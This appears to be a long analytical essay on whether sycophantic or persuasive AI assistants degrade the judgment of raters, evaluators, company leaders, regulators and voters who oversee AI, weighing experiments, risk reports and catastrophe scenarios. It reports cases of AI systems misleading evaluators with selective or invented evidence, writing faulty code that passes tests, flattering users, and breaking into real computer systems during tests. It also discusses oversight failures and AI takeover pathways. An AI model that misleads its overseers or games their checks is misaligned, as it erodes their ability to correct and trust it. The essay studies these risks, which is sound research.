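Flattery should drive people's opinions apart because it strengthens what each person already thinks, while using the same models should draw their opinions together. People who worry about assistants often predict both effects. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider them compatible, because people can adopt the same language and framing while their underlying beliefs diverge. For example, if an assistant describes the flood wall in terms of its cost per household, supporters and opponents might all start arguing about that cost while each side grows surer of its conclusion. The AI-assisted writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment likewise came across as both more alike and more extreme.

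Both effects can even occur within a single belief. Let x be a person's opinion on a scale where zero is neutral. Suppose that flattery pushes the opinion outward by cx, and that the assistant's own answer m pulls it a fraction a of the way from x toward m. The new opinion is

x + cx + a(m − x) = (1 + c − a)x + am.

The differences between people are multiplied by 1 + c − a, and everyone also shifts by the same amount, a × m. If c is larger than a, people move apart, but if their opinions averaged zero to begin with, the average still moves toward the assistant's answer, m. For example, with c = 0.3 and a = 0.1, the gaps between people grow by a fifth while the average moves a tenth of the way to m. The gaps cannot both widen and narrow, so anyone who predicts both effects on the same question should say which they expect to be larger.

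The answer probably varies by question. Someone who has never thought about flood walls will mostly absorb the assistant's answer because they have no opinion for it to flatter, but someone who has campaigned against the wall for years has strong opinions it can flatter. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that hardened beliefs become a problem for society only if assistants displace sources that used to expose people to disagreement, long-term memory and personalization become common, and developers gain more from keeping users than from correcting them.

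So far, ordinary assistants seem to tend to make people's judgments more alike, at least on everyday decisions. The judgments of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants grew more similar after they used an unmodified chatbot, and Rathje and colleagues found that a chatbot made opinions more extreme only when they had told it to validate people.

A better test would randomly assign people to different assistants or to none, ask them repeatedly over several months for their opinions, confidence and reasons, and then show everyone the same correction. If sharing a model makes people's opinions more alike, each group's average should move toward its own assistant's answer, and its members should start giving the same reasons. If flattery hardens beliefs, opinions within each group should move further apart, and the correction should change fewer minds than it does among people without an assistant.

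### Evidence that assistants correct beliefs

In 2024, Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory explain it to an AI model, which then argued against it using evidence that addressed their reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.15 in another. These effects are unusually large, and researchers had long doubted that a short intervention could shift such beliefs much.

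In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,193 Americans to find out why it works. With GPT-5.2, average confidence in the conspiracy theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a fall of 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated. About 23% of those who had leaned toward believing the theory now leaned against it, so most still believed it, though less firmly.

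Most of the effect came from the evidence the AI presented. In a parallel experiment with GPT-4, the usual conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points, compared with 3.8 when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did halving the length of its replies. People with little trust in AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less. This suggests that participants were responding to reasons and not just deferring to a machine, which matters for premise 2 because blind deference is what ruins the vote in the voter example. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to conspiracy theories about events that are still unfolding.

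Assistants can also correct what people believe about their opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Americans spent ten minutes asking a chatbot about environmental policy while it answered as a typical member of the other party. Their estimates of that party's views became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and their feelings toward its members warmed by 4.3 points out of 100. These are before-and-after comparisons of the same people, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice.

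The evidence on political information more generally is weaker. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of an experimental chatbot that helps people choose a party mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterward. But people who have just talked to a flattering assistant might well say the same.

An assistant can also help people talk to each other. In the experiment reported in *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), an AI suggested rewordings to people arguing about politics online, who could send, edit or ignore them. Conversations improved, and participants became more committed to treating opponents' views with respect. Better conversation does not guarantee better conclusions, but it gives people more chances to correct each other, which the flood-wall voters needed after the newspaper's mistake.

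### Evidence that the same ability can mislead

In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers told the AI which beliefs to argue against. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue either for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. An ordinary version of GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points when told to argue against the theory and raised it by 11.9 when told to argue for it. Participants considered its arguments stronger when it was promoting the theory, although 23% of its claims were false in that case, compared with 4.5% when it was debunking.

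Telling the model to use only accurate arguments shifted the balance toward the truth. The model still lowered belief by 11 points, but raised it by only 4.6. The 4.6-point rise is a real-life example of what Chandra and colleagues modeled, a chatbot that misleads its user with true facts alone. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. The induced beliefs were easy to reverse. When participants in an earlier round of the study learned that the AI had misled them and heard its claims rebutted, their belief fell to about six points below where it had started.

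*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest persuasion study, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models that tried to win them over to a position on one of 707 ordinary political issues. On average, the conversations moved people's opinions by about 9 points out of 100. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move them by about 16. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

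Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

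In the study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and about 12.5 percentage points fewer of its claims were accurate. This comparison is relevant to unintended distortion because the difference came from OpenAI's own updates, and nothing suggests that the company was trying to make the model better at swaying voters. However, both versions were following instructions to persuade, so the comparison does not show that the newer one misled people who simply asked it a question.

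Models have continued to get better at persuasion. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), they now persuade people better than elite competitive debaters do, a group that included four world champions. But participants in these experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long, fact-heavy political argument with a chatbot. Persuaders with opposing aims may also partly cancel each other out, but this would not happen with a slant that every assistant shared.

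### The likely net effect

On factual questions that people ask one at a time, assistants probably make beliefs more accurate on average. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made smaller errors after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and the hospital novices improved both alone and in committees. The large corrections of conspiracy beliefs are weaker evidence, because few believers ask an assistant to argue with them. Without that request, the assistant may flatter them, as Kirgis and colleagues found with GPT-5.

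The effect on groups is less certain, because it depends on whether the assistant is more accurate than the group would have been without it. On Spiro's questions, the combined forecast of Metaculus users had a squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best of the three models. A group like that could become less accurate by relying on an assistant, even one that makes many of its members more accurate. Those models are now old, though, and newer ones may be as accurate as the group.

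None of these experiments followed a large group making real decisions with and without ordinary assistants, so the evidence fits either a modest net gain or a modest net loss. A gain seems somewhat more likely, because people often keep their own judgment when they can check the answer, and many of them would otherwise have shared a worse source. If so, premise 2 is more likely false than true for the average question.

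An assistant can make groups more accurate on average and still make it more likely that they all fail together. Suppose ten towns each vote on the same flood wall design, and each majority is right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten choose wrongly is practically zero, and a town that chooses wrongly can learn from its neighbors. Now suppose half the voters in every town copy one assistant that is right 99% of the time, which is almost always enough to decide the vote. Every town judges better than before, but there is now a 1% chance that all ten build the same useless wall.

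## The judgments on which oversight of AI depends

Premise 3 is that assistants affect judgments on which oversight of AI depends. Many people share that oversight. Raters judge a model's answers, evaluators test the finished model, and company leaders decide whether to release it. Regulators, courts, journalists and voters can then object. An assistant could affect any of these decisions, but the only direct evidence that assistants make people's judgments worse concerns raters.

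### Users and raters

Developers train a model on raters' judgments of which of its answers is better. Because the model writes the answers they judge, training could teach it to win approval for wrong ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed that this can happen without anyone intending it. They used standard methods to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the answers, allowing up to three minutes for each. They also paid ten engineering and computing students to judge the programs, allowing up to ten minutes for each. These ten could run the programs and write their own tests.

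Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On the passages, the share of answers that people misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one method of scoring answers during training, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. On the programs, the share rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. People were judging whether each answer was right or wrong, so the 58.5% error rate was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

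The evaluators were as skilled as before, but the trained models' mistakes were harder to spot, because the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. The programming result is slightly less direct than the other, because the model trained on an imitation of human ratings. It was rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, since evaluators in a pilot had written only two or three simple ones.

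These models were tiny by current standards, and the evaluators had only minutes. A better model makes fewer mistakes for evaluators to miss, though the remaining ones may be harder to find. Later research suggests that the problem persists in some form. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models still often score agreement higher than correction, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that the Claude users they studied tended to approve of conversations that could distort their beliefs.

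The best safeguard is to check answers without relying on a hurried person. Developers now train models partly on problems whose answers a computer can verify, which works for mathematics and code. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that most conversations have no answer that can be verified this way, so training on them still rewards whatever people find helpful.

### Evaluators and safety staff

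Evaluators decide whether a model is too dangerous to use. Some work for the developer and others for outside organizations such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

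The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists largely of judgments expressed in words. The report concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims, such as one about experience with earlier models, are each worded only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but somebody has to judge how independent they are.

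Evaluators still have to rely on judgment when they have better access. In November, METR published a second review after Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data on how far AI was speeding up its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure about it.

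Assistants already do some of the evaluators' work. In a section of Anthropic's August report, Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models, including Claude itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a larger role. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations, because somebody had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic used AI agents to search for the relevant records and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR, staff discovered a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then filtered about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, which turned up nothing else as serious. One person working full time, at five minutes per record,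 would need almost 400 years to read those 9.2 million.

Missing the records was an ordinary mistake, since nothing suggests that the agents were telling staff what the staff hoped to hear. An outside reviewer's request led to the correction. But evaluators who cannot read the records themselves have to trust the assistant's reading, and over time they may get worse at checking it.

The best-known evidence of such skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the tool arrived and 22.4% of the time in the three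 months after. The researchers did not assign the tool at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Marking spots on a screen is also very different from discussing a safety argument, so the result may not carry over to AI assistants that do the latter.

Relying on AI does not always weaken skill. In the Chinese experiment by He and colleagues, novices who lost access to AI halfway through still diagnosed lung cancer better than those who had never had it. The novices were learning a skill with the AI's help, while the endoscopists may have let an existing skill decline. Experienced AI evaluators are more like the endoscopists, and new recruits are more like the novices.

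Evidence about assistants that produce text is thinner. Lee and colleagues (2025), cited by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, found that people put less effort into questioning a problem's framing when they work with a language model, but the study relied on workers' own accounts of their thinking. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on skill loss from AI. A keyword search can miss papers, and medical journals do publish such research. Still, the people who build assistants seem to have paid little attention to how they affect the skills of users, including their own colleagues.

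Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would help against errors that an AI assistant introduced into the evaluators' judgment, as well as against human bias, provided the outside scientists did not simply ask the same assistant. Publishing the evidence is hard in practice. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research, to avoid helping competitors.

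### Company leaders

Company leaders decide whether to release a model, hold it back or slow down its development. They may discuss these decisions with an assistant, but a sycophantic model can also influence them by being popular with users. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 despite its expert testers' doubts, partly because trial users liked it. This is probably the clearest known case of sycophancy distorting an oversight decision, and it didn't depend on anyone at OpenAI taking an assistant's advice.

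Leaders also depend on the models they might have to restrict. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's products and internal systems. Withdrawing Claude would be expensive, so leaders have an ordinary conflict of interest that gives them a reason to think well of it even if it never flatters them. It is unknown whether conversations with assistants also distort leaders' judgment, since none of the experiments described so far tested executives.

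Leaders do sometimes act on bad news. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. But outsiders have little power to make them act. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can request an outside review of the risk report, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, though Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and socially too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which could bias their evaluations even if they never used an AI assistant.

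### Regulators, legislators and courts

Legislators decide what AI companies may do, regulators decide whether a company has complied, and courts settle disputes about both. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI can weaken these institutions, including their ability to govern AI. They describe an institution as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens tell it what they want and know, for example by voting, suing or commenting on a proposed rule. In the processing stage, it weighs this input and decides. In the feedback stage, it publishes the decision and its reasons, so that people can challenge them and respond better next time. The loop fails if any stage stops influencing the next.

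Assistants can degrade what the public tells officials by making everyone's arguments more alike and their beliefs more rigid. They can also leave officials with more appeals and comments than they can read, because the effort of writing one used to limit the number. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local election offices so many requests for records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections. They did this without advanced AI, and an assistant can now write thousands of different, well-argued letters with almost no effort from the sender. An agency could use AI to sort the letters, but its errors would then determine whom officials hear from. Fees or complicated forms would also reduce the number, but mostly by shutting out people with little time or money.

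The feedback stage works less well when an institution lets AI make decisions that the institution cannot explain. A court can question an official who refused someone a benefit. An AI system can also produce an explanation, but nobody can yet reliably confirm that the explanation describes how the system reached its decision. One system may decide millions of cases, and trade secrecy may keep investigators from examining it. A regulator faces the same obstacles when it investigates a company that has used AI to make decisions.

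Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that a government that buys an AI assistant also gets the developer's defaults about which answers and framings are acceptable. An agency with the expertise could change some of these defaults. Otherwise, officials might draft rules for an AI company with help from that company's own model, a conflict of interest they would hardly accept in a human adviser.

Only part of this argument concerns distorted judgment. Too many letters would overwhelm an agency even if its staff reasoned perfectly. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also fear that citizens will lose bargaining power once AI can replace their labor, and that governments will then listen to them less. They support the argument with political theory and individual cases rather than measurements of how any agency's decisions have changed, and they accept that institutions already favored wealthy and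 well-organized groups.

The most relevant experimental evidence comes from Röttger and colleagues, who found that AI help changes readers' impression of the writer. But those readers were members of the public, and none of the studies described here tested officials, legislators or judges.

Existing safeguards mostly apply to individual uses of AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but that oversight would not reveal that an agency was misreading its mail. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest ways of consulting the public that are harder to flood, such as having people vote on short statements instead of sending letters, or consulting a randomly selected panel of citizens.

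### Voters and the press

Voters decide whether to support politicians who want to restrict AI, and editors decide which warnings about it to publish. Both can ask an assistant what to think about AI. The experiments on political opinion found that an assistant can shift people's views when researchers give it a slant, while an ordinary chatbot had little effect. Jakesch and colleagues chose the topic that was probably closest to AI policy, whether social media is good for society.

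Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a study of how ordinary models also adapt to users' politics. Karadal and Kekulluoglu (2025) found that once a model has inferred a user's political orientation, it shifts its vocabulary and framing to match, even on unrelated topics. But fears about the influence of personalization have proved exaggerated before. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also review research showing that recommendation algorithms have had minimal effects on political segregation, and that people's online contacts are less politically uniform than those they meet face to face. They argue that assistants may have more influence than these algorithms, since assistants can respond to a person's particular doubts and increasingly remember earlier conversations.

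A slant would matter most if all the leading assistants shared it, for instance if each described proposals to regulate AI in the industry's terms. Newspapers and opposition parties provide some protection, because they have an interest in exposing such a slant.

### How good these judgments were already

People misjudged AI for reasons that have little to do with AI assistants. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, were the least accurate. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, would be 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Most of the forecasts erred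 in the same direction, so averaging them would not have removed the error.

The public also expects slower progress in AI than the industry does. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reported that 91% of the staff who answered its survey, but only 39% of US adults, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

Researchers can also misjudge the effects of assistants. Most of the researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed wrongly predicted how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's decisions.

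AI has changed quickly and the evidence about it is hard to interpret, which seems enough to explain most of these errors. To show that assistants made oversight worse, one would have to compare the judgments of people who use them with the poor judgments people make without them, not with those of an ideally informed public. Assistants might even improve these judgments, since a legislator who last tried a chatbot in 2023 could learn a lot about current models by using one.

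### Whether a few experts with formal tests are enough

One can accept all of this and still reject premise 3. On this view, a few hundred specialists do the oversight that could prevent a catastrophe, and they rely on formal tests whose scores flattery can't change, because a model either completes a dangerous task or fails.

Formal tests protect against distortion, but they stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the company's February 2026 report adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic's models had by then passed most of its tests of whether they could work autonomously, so the report's conclusion about their abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Those staff were judging an assistant they could use every day, and an assistant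 might distort that kind of judgment.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did no better than chance on their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether models that do well on companies' alignment tests have become safer or only learned to pass them, so someone has to judge how much a good score means.

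The specialists also need other people's support. METR sees confidential evidence because companies allow it, and only a law could force them to. Legislators are unlikely to pass such a law, or fund its enforcement, if voters see no need for it.

Premise 3 is therefore probably true in a weak sense. The people who oversee AI use assistants or depend on people who do, and their work requires a lot of judgment that formal tests cannot replace. There is little evidence for the stronger claim that assistants are already making most of these people judge worse.

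An experiment could test that claim for evaluators. Researchers could plant errors in a risk report, give it to professional evaluators, and let a randomly chosen half work with an AI assistant. They could also tell some evaluators in each half beforehand that a respected colleague considered the report sound. If the assistant merely reinforces what evaluators already believe, those who heard the colleague's opinion should miss more errors with its help than without it. The assistant might instead help everyone find more errors, as AI helped the novices reading lung scans.

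## From weaker oversight to catastrophe

Even if assistants somewhat impair the judgment of the people who oversee AI, the argument needs further premises to connect this to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Premise 4 is that people do not notice and repair the damage in time, and premise 5 is that weaker oversight makes an existential catastrophe substantially more likely.

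How plausible these premises are depends on the role distortion plays. It could cause a catastrophe directly, be one of many harms that together gradually weaken a society, or be a risk factor that makes some other disaster harder to stop. Distortion would have to be enormous and permanent to cause a catastrophe directly. As a risk factor, it can be small and temporary, and make no difference most of the time, but still matter if it is present when something else goes wrong.

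### Distortion as a direct cause

Distortion alone would be an existential catastrophe only if people lived indefinitely by beliefs and values that were not really their own. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility in their study of Claude conversations, writing that at the extreme people might become "substrates" through which AI lives. They cite Temple (2024), who considers that an existential risk in its own right.

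*A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes how such a state could become stable. In its scenario, people increasingly defer to AI systems, and groups form around particular systems and hand over their resources to them. The systems then trade with each other over how to use nearly all the resources humanity could ever reach. If a group started from a mistake, none of its members would still be thinking independently enough to find it.

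Current evidence gives little support to this scenario. The experiments on political opinion and conspiracy theories found partial shifts, and Costello and colleagues easily reversed the false beliefs their chatbot had induced. People might trust much more capable assistants far more deeply, so the scenario remains possible, but it requires almost everyone to stop checking permanently.

### The accumulative pathway

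*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an AI that surpasses human intelligence causes abrupt, large-scale events that kill everyone or permanently cripple humanity's potential. The usual example is an AI that takes over the world's resources to pursue its goal of making paperclips. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event".

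Her accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a serious total. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connected systems and grows as those systems react to each other. Past some threshold, even a small shock can make the whole system collapse.

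Her illustration is a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", named after the initials of its main risks. Several problems have been building up by then:

- **Manipulation:** Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible.
- **Insecurity:** Criminals control networks of hacked household devices, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and people cannot tell whether a message from a friend is genuine.
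- **Surveillance and the erosion of trust:** Governments watch everybody, and citizens censor themselves.
- **Economic destabilization:** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
- **Rights infringement:** AI systems routinely invade people's privacy and single some of them out unfairly.

The collapse then takes four steps.

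1. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents at once.
2. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, crash, and people riot.
3. Years of disinformation have left people so divided and distrustful that they cannot restore order together. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail.
4. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

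Unintended distortion plays only a small part in this scenario. Most of the manipulation is deliberate, and a cyberattack sets off the collapse. Distorted judgment matters mainly at the third step, when people urgently need to agree on what has happened and whom to believe. The loss of power on three continents might have caused chaos even if their judgment had been sound, and the scenario is not detailed enough to show whether it would have.

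Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful for prediction. She replies that the world is this complex, and that the hypothesis gives regulators signs to monitor, such as several systems weakening together. This is a good reason to study the hypothesis, but nobody yet knows where the thresholds are. She calls for computer simulations to develop and test the idea. Until someone runs them, almost any set of bad trends could count as the beginning of a collapse.

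Bales reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. In his "polycrisis" model, AI will cause several distinct harms, these will interact and do much more damage together than they would separately, and the total could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He argues that the harms interact because some of them reduce a society's capacity to deal with the others. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid exhausted British hospitals. Wealthy people who can protect themselves have less reason to act. Disinformation, combined with very rapid change, can leave people so ignorant and distrustful that they cannot agree on what the problem is.

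Only the last of these concerns distortion, and Bales has disinformation in mind more than flattery. He acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. He claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, and he sets aside most of the ways AI could help because he wants to understand the cases that go badly. That makes sense when deciding what to investigate, but it means his argument cannot show how likely those cases are.

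### Culture that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI seeking power. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in those roles, the systems lose that second reason to serve people.

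The part of the argument about culture is the most relevant to distortion. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as competing to spread. Some harmful ideas spread very well, but an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful idea could be. If AI systems increasingly write, select and consume culture, an idea could spread widely without a healthy human community to sustain it.

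Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behavior in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm. It spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

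Kulveit and colleagues warn that having the state regulate culture to protect it would give the state more power over what citizens believe. Giving citizens more control over the state would instead leave the state more exposed to whatever has distorted the culture. Distorted judgment could therefore make disempowerment harder to resist. But their argument does not depend on it, because people could lose their jobs and political influence to AI even if every assistant told them the truth.

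Sharma and colleagues connect their conversation study to this scenario by arguing that people working with AI assistants will compete with people working alone before AI systems compete with people directly. If those with assistants win because they are faster, but their work no longer reflects their values, a growing amount of important work will express values that nobody quite holds. In a hypothetical example, someone who wants to save a forest but is short of time has an AI draft a public comment, and the draft misstates the person's position.

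They also argue that these effects compound, since a person who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect it. They cannot test this with their data, because they looked at conversations one at a time. Two of the researchers, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the connection extends that paper's argument more than it independently supports it.

### Distortion as a risk factor

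Much weaker distortion could be enough for a catastrophe if the main danger comes from another source, such as a power-seeking AI. Bales argues that such an AI could more easily take over a society already in crisis, because people would be less likely to recognize the danger, agree to act and coordinate a response. On this account, distortion and a power-seeking AI could contribute to the same catastrophe, since distortion would make the AI harder to stop.

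A simple calculation illustrates how much this could matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a serious AI failure arises, that overseers miss 10% of such failures, and that every failure they miss ends in catastrophe. The annual risk is then 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%, and the risk over ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^10 ≈ 2.0%.

If overseers miss 15% of failures instead, the ten-year risk is about 3.0%. The table repeats the calculation for rarer and more frequent failures.

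| Chance of a serious failure each year | Ten-year risk if overseers miss 10% | Ten-year risk if overseers miss 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 18.3% | 26.3% |

The risk rises by about half in each row, or slightly less when failures are very common. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore still agree on the proportional increase in danger from weaker oversight. They would disagree about whether that increase is worth worrying about, since it is a quarter of a percentage point in the first row and eight points in the last.

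Premise 5 is thus easy to satisfy if the miss rate rises by half, but no one has measured how assistants change that rate. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the share of programs that people misjudged rose by about half after the model's training, but those people were students with ten minutes per program. Assistants might also help overseers find more failures. If they cut the miss rate from 10% to 8%, the ten-year risk in the main example would fall to 1.6%.

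The miss rate could rise even if no individual overseer became worse. Suppose two teams check every model, and a failure gets through only if both miss it. If each team misses 32% of failures and their mistakes are independent, both miss about 10%. Now suppose both start to rely on the same assistant, and their mistakes become correlated. If each misses a share q and the correlation is ρ, the share that both miss is

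q² + ρq(1 − q).

With q = 0.32, a correlation of only 0.23 raises this to about 15%. Each team's record would be unchanged, so checking the teams separately would not reveal the problem. Real teams probably share some blind spots already, in which case a common assistant would add fewer new ones.

### Whether people would notice and repair the damage

Premise 4 has some prominent support. The 30 authors of *AI Epistemic Risks* include Kasirzadeh, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who showed that AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories. Yang and colleagues identify three main ways in which AI could damage collective judgment:

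- **Persuasion and manipulation**, which includes unintended effects such as sycophancy.
- **Cognitive offloading**, in which people let AI do their thinking and may lose some of the ability to do it themselves.
- **Feedback loops** among people and AI systems, which narrow the range of ideas that both draw on.

They argue that these probably amplify one another. For example, someone who has stopped practicing an argument is presumably easier to persuade. They also suggest that it may be critical to act before AI erodes people's capacity to deal with such problems, because society would otherwise have to assess the harm with impaired judgment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar trap. If people stop trusting fact-checkers and other ways of verifying information, those safeguards become less effective just as people need them more.

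Some experimental evidence supports the second mechanism. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized trials that found the effects named in its title, and presents them as evidence for gradual disempowerment. It also acknowledges that there is little evidence on how such scenarios would develop. The medical novices He and colleagues studied kept their skill after losing the AI, so the effect probably depends on whether people use AI to learn a task or to avoid doing it.

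Critics reply that societies adapt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as passive. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later did the same to threshing machines. People have already gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Workers have also bargained over AI through unions, as Hollywood's writers did in 2023. Jedlička adds that countries regulate AI very differently, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

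This is a serious objection, though Jedlička overstates it a little, since Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues reply that societies develop "antibodies" to new dangers, as they slowly did to spam and addictive social media, but that AI may change culture faster than people can learn to handle it. Distortion is also harder to organize against than unemployment, because people whose assistants have made them overconfident may feel better informed than ever, whereas weavers knew that machines had taken their work.

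Resistance could still protect oversight by accident. Workers who want to keep their jobs might win laws that slow AI down, even if they never think about sycophancy. But Jedlička also warns that some of the most serious disruption could come from how societies react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, so an active public could also do harm. Bales accepts that dramatic accidents might lead to more careful regulation, but doubts that a society in a polycrisis would be better off overall.

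Critics can also point to the fear that algorithms would trap people in "filter bubbles" with those who agree with them. Research has found that these algorithms have minimal effects on political segregation. Before ChatGPT's release, *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) similarly warned that persuasive AI could split the world into isolated "epistemic communities" even if nobody misused it. So far, ordinary assistants seem to make judgments more alike, at least on everyday decisions.

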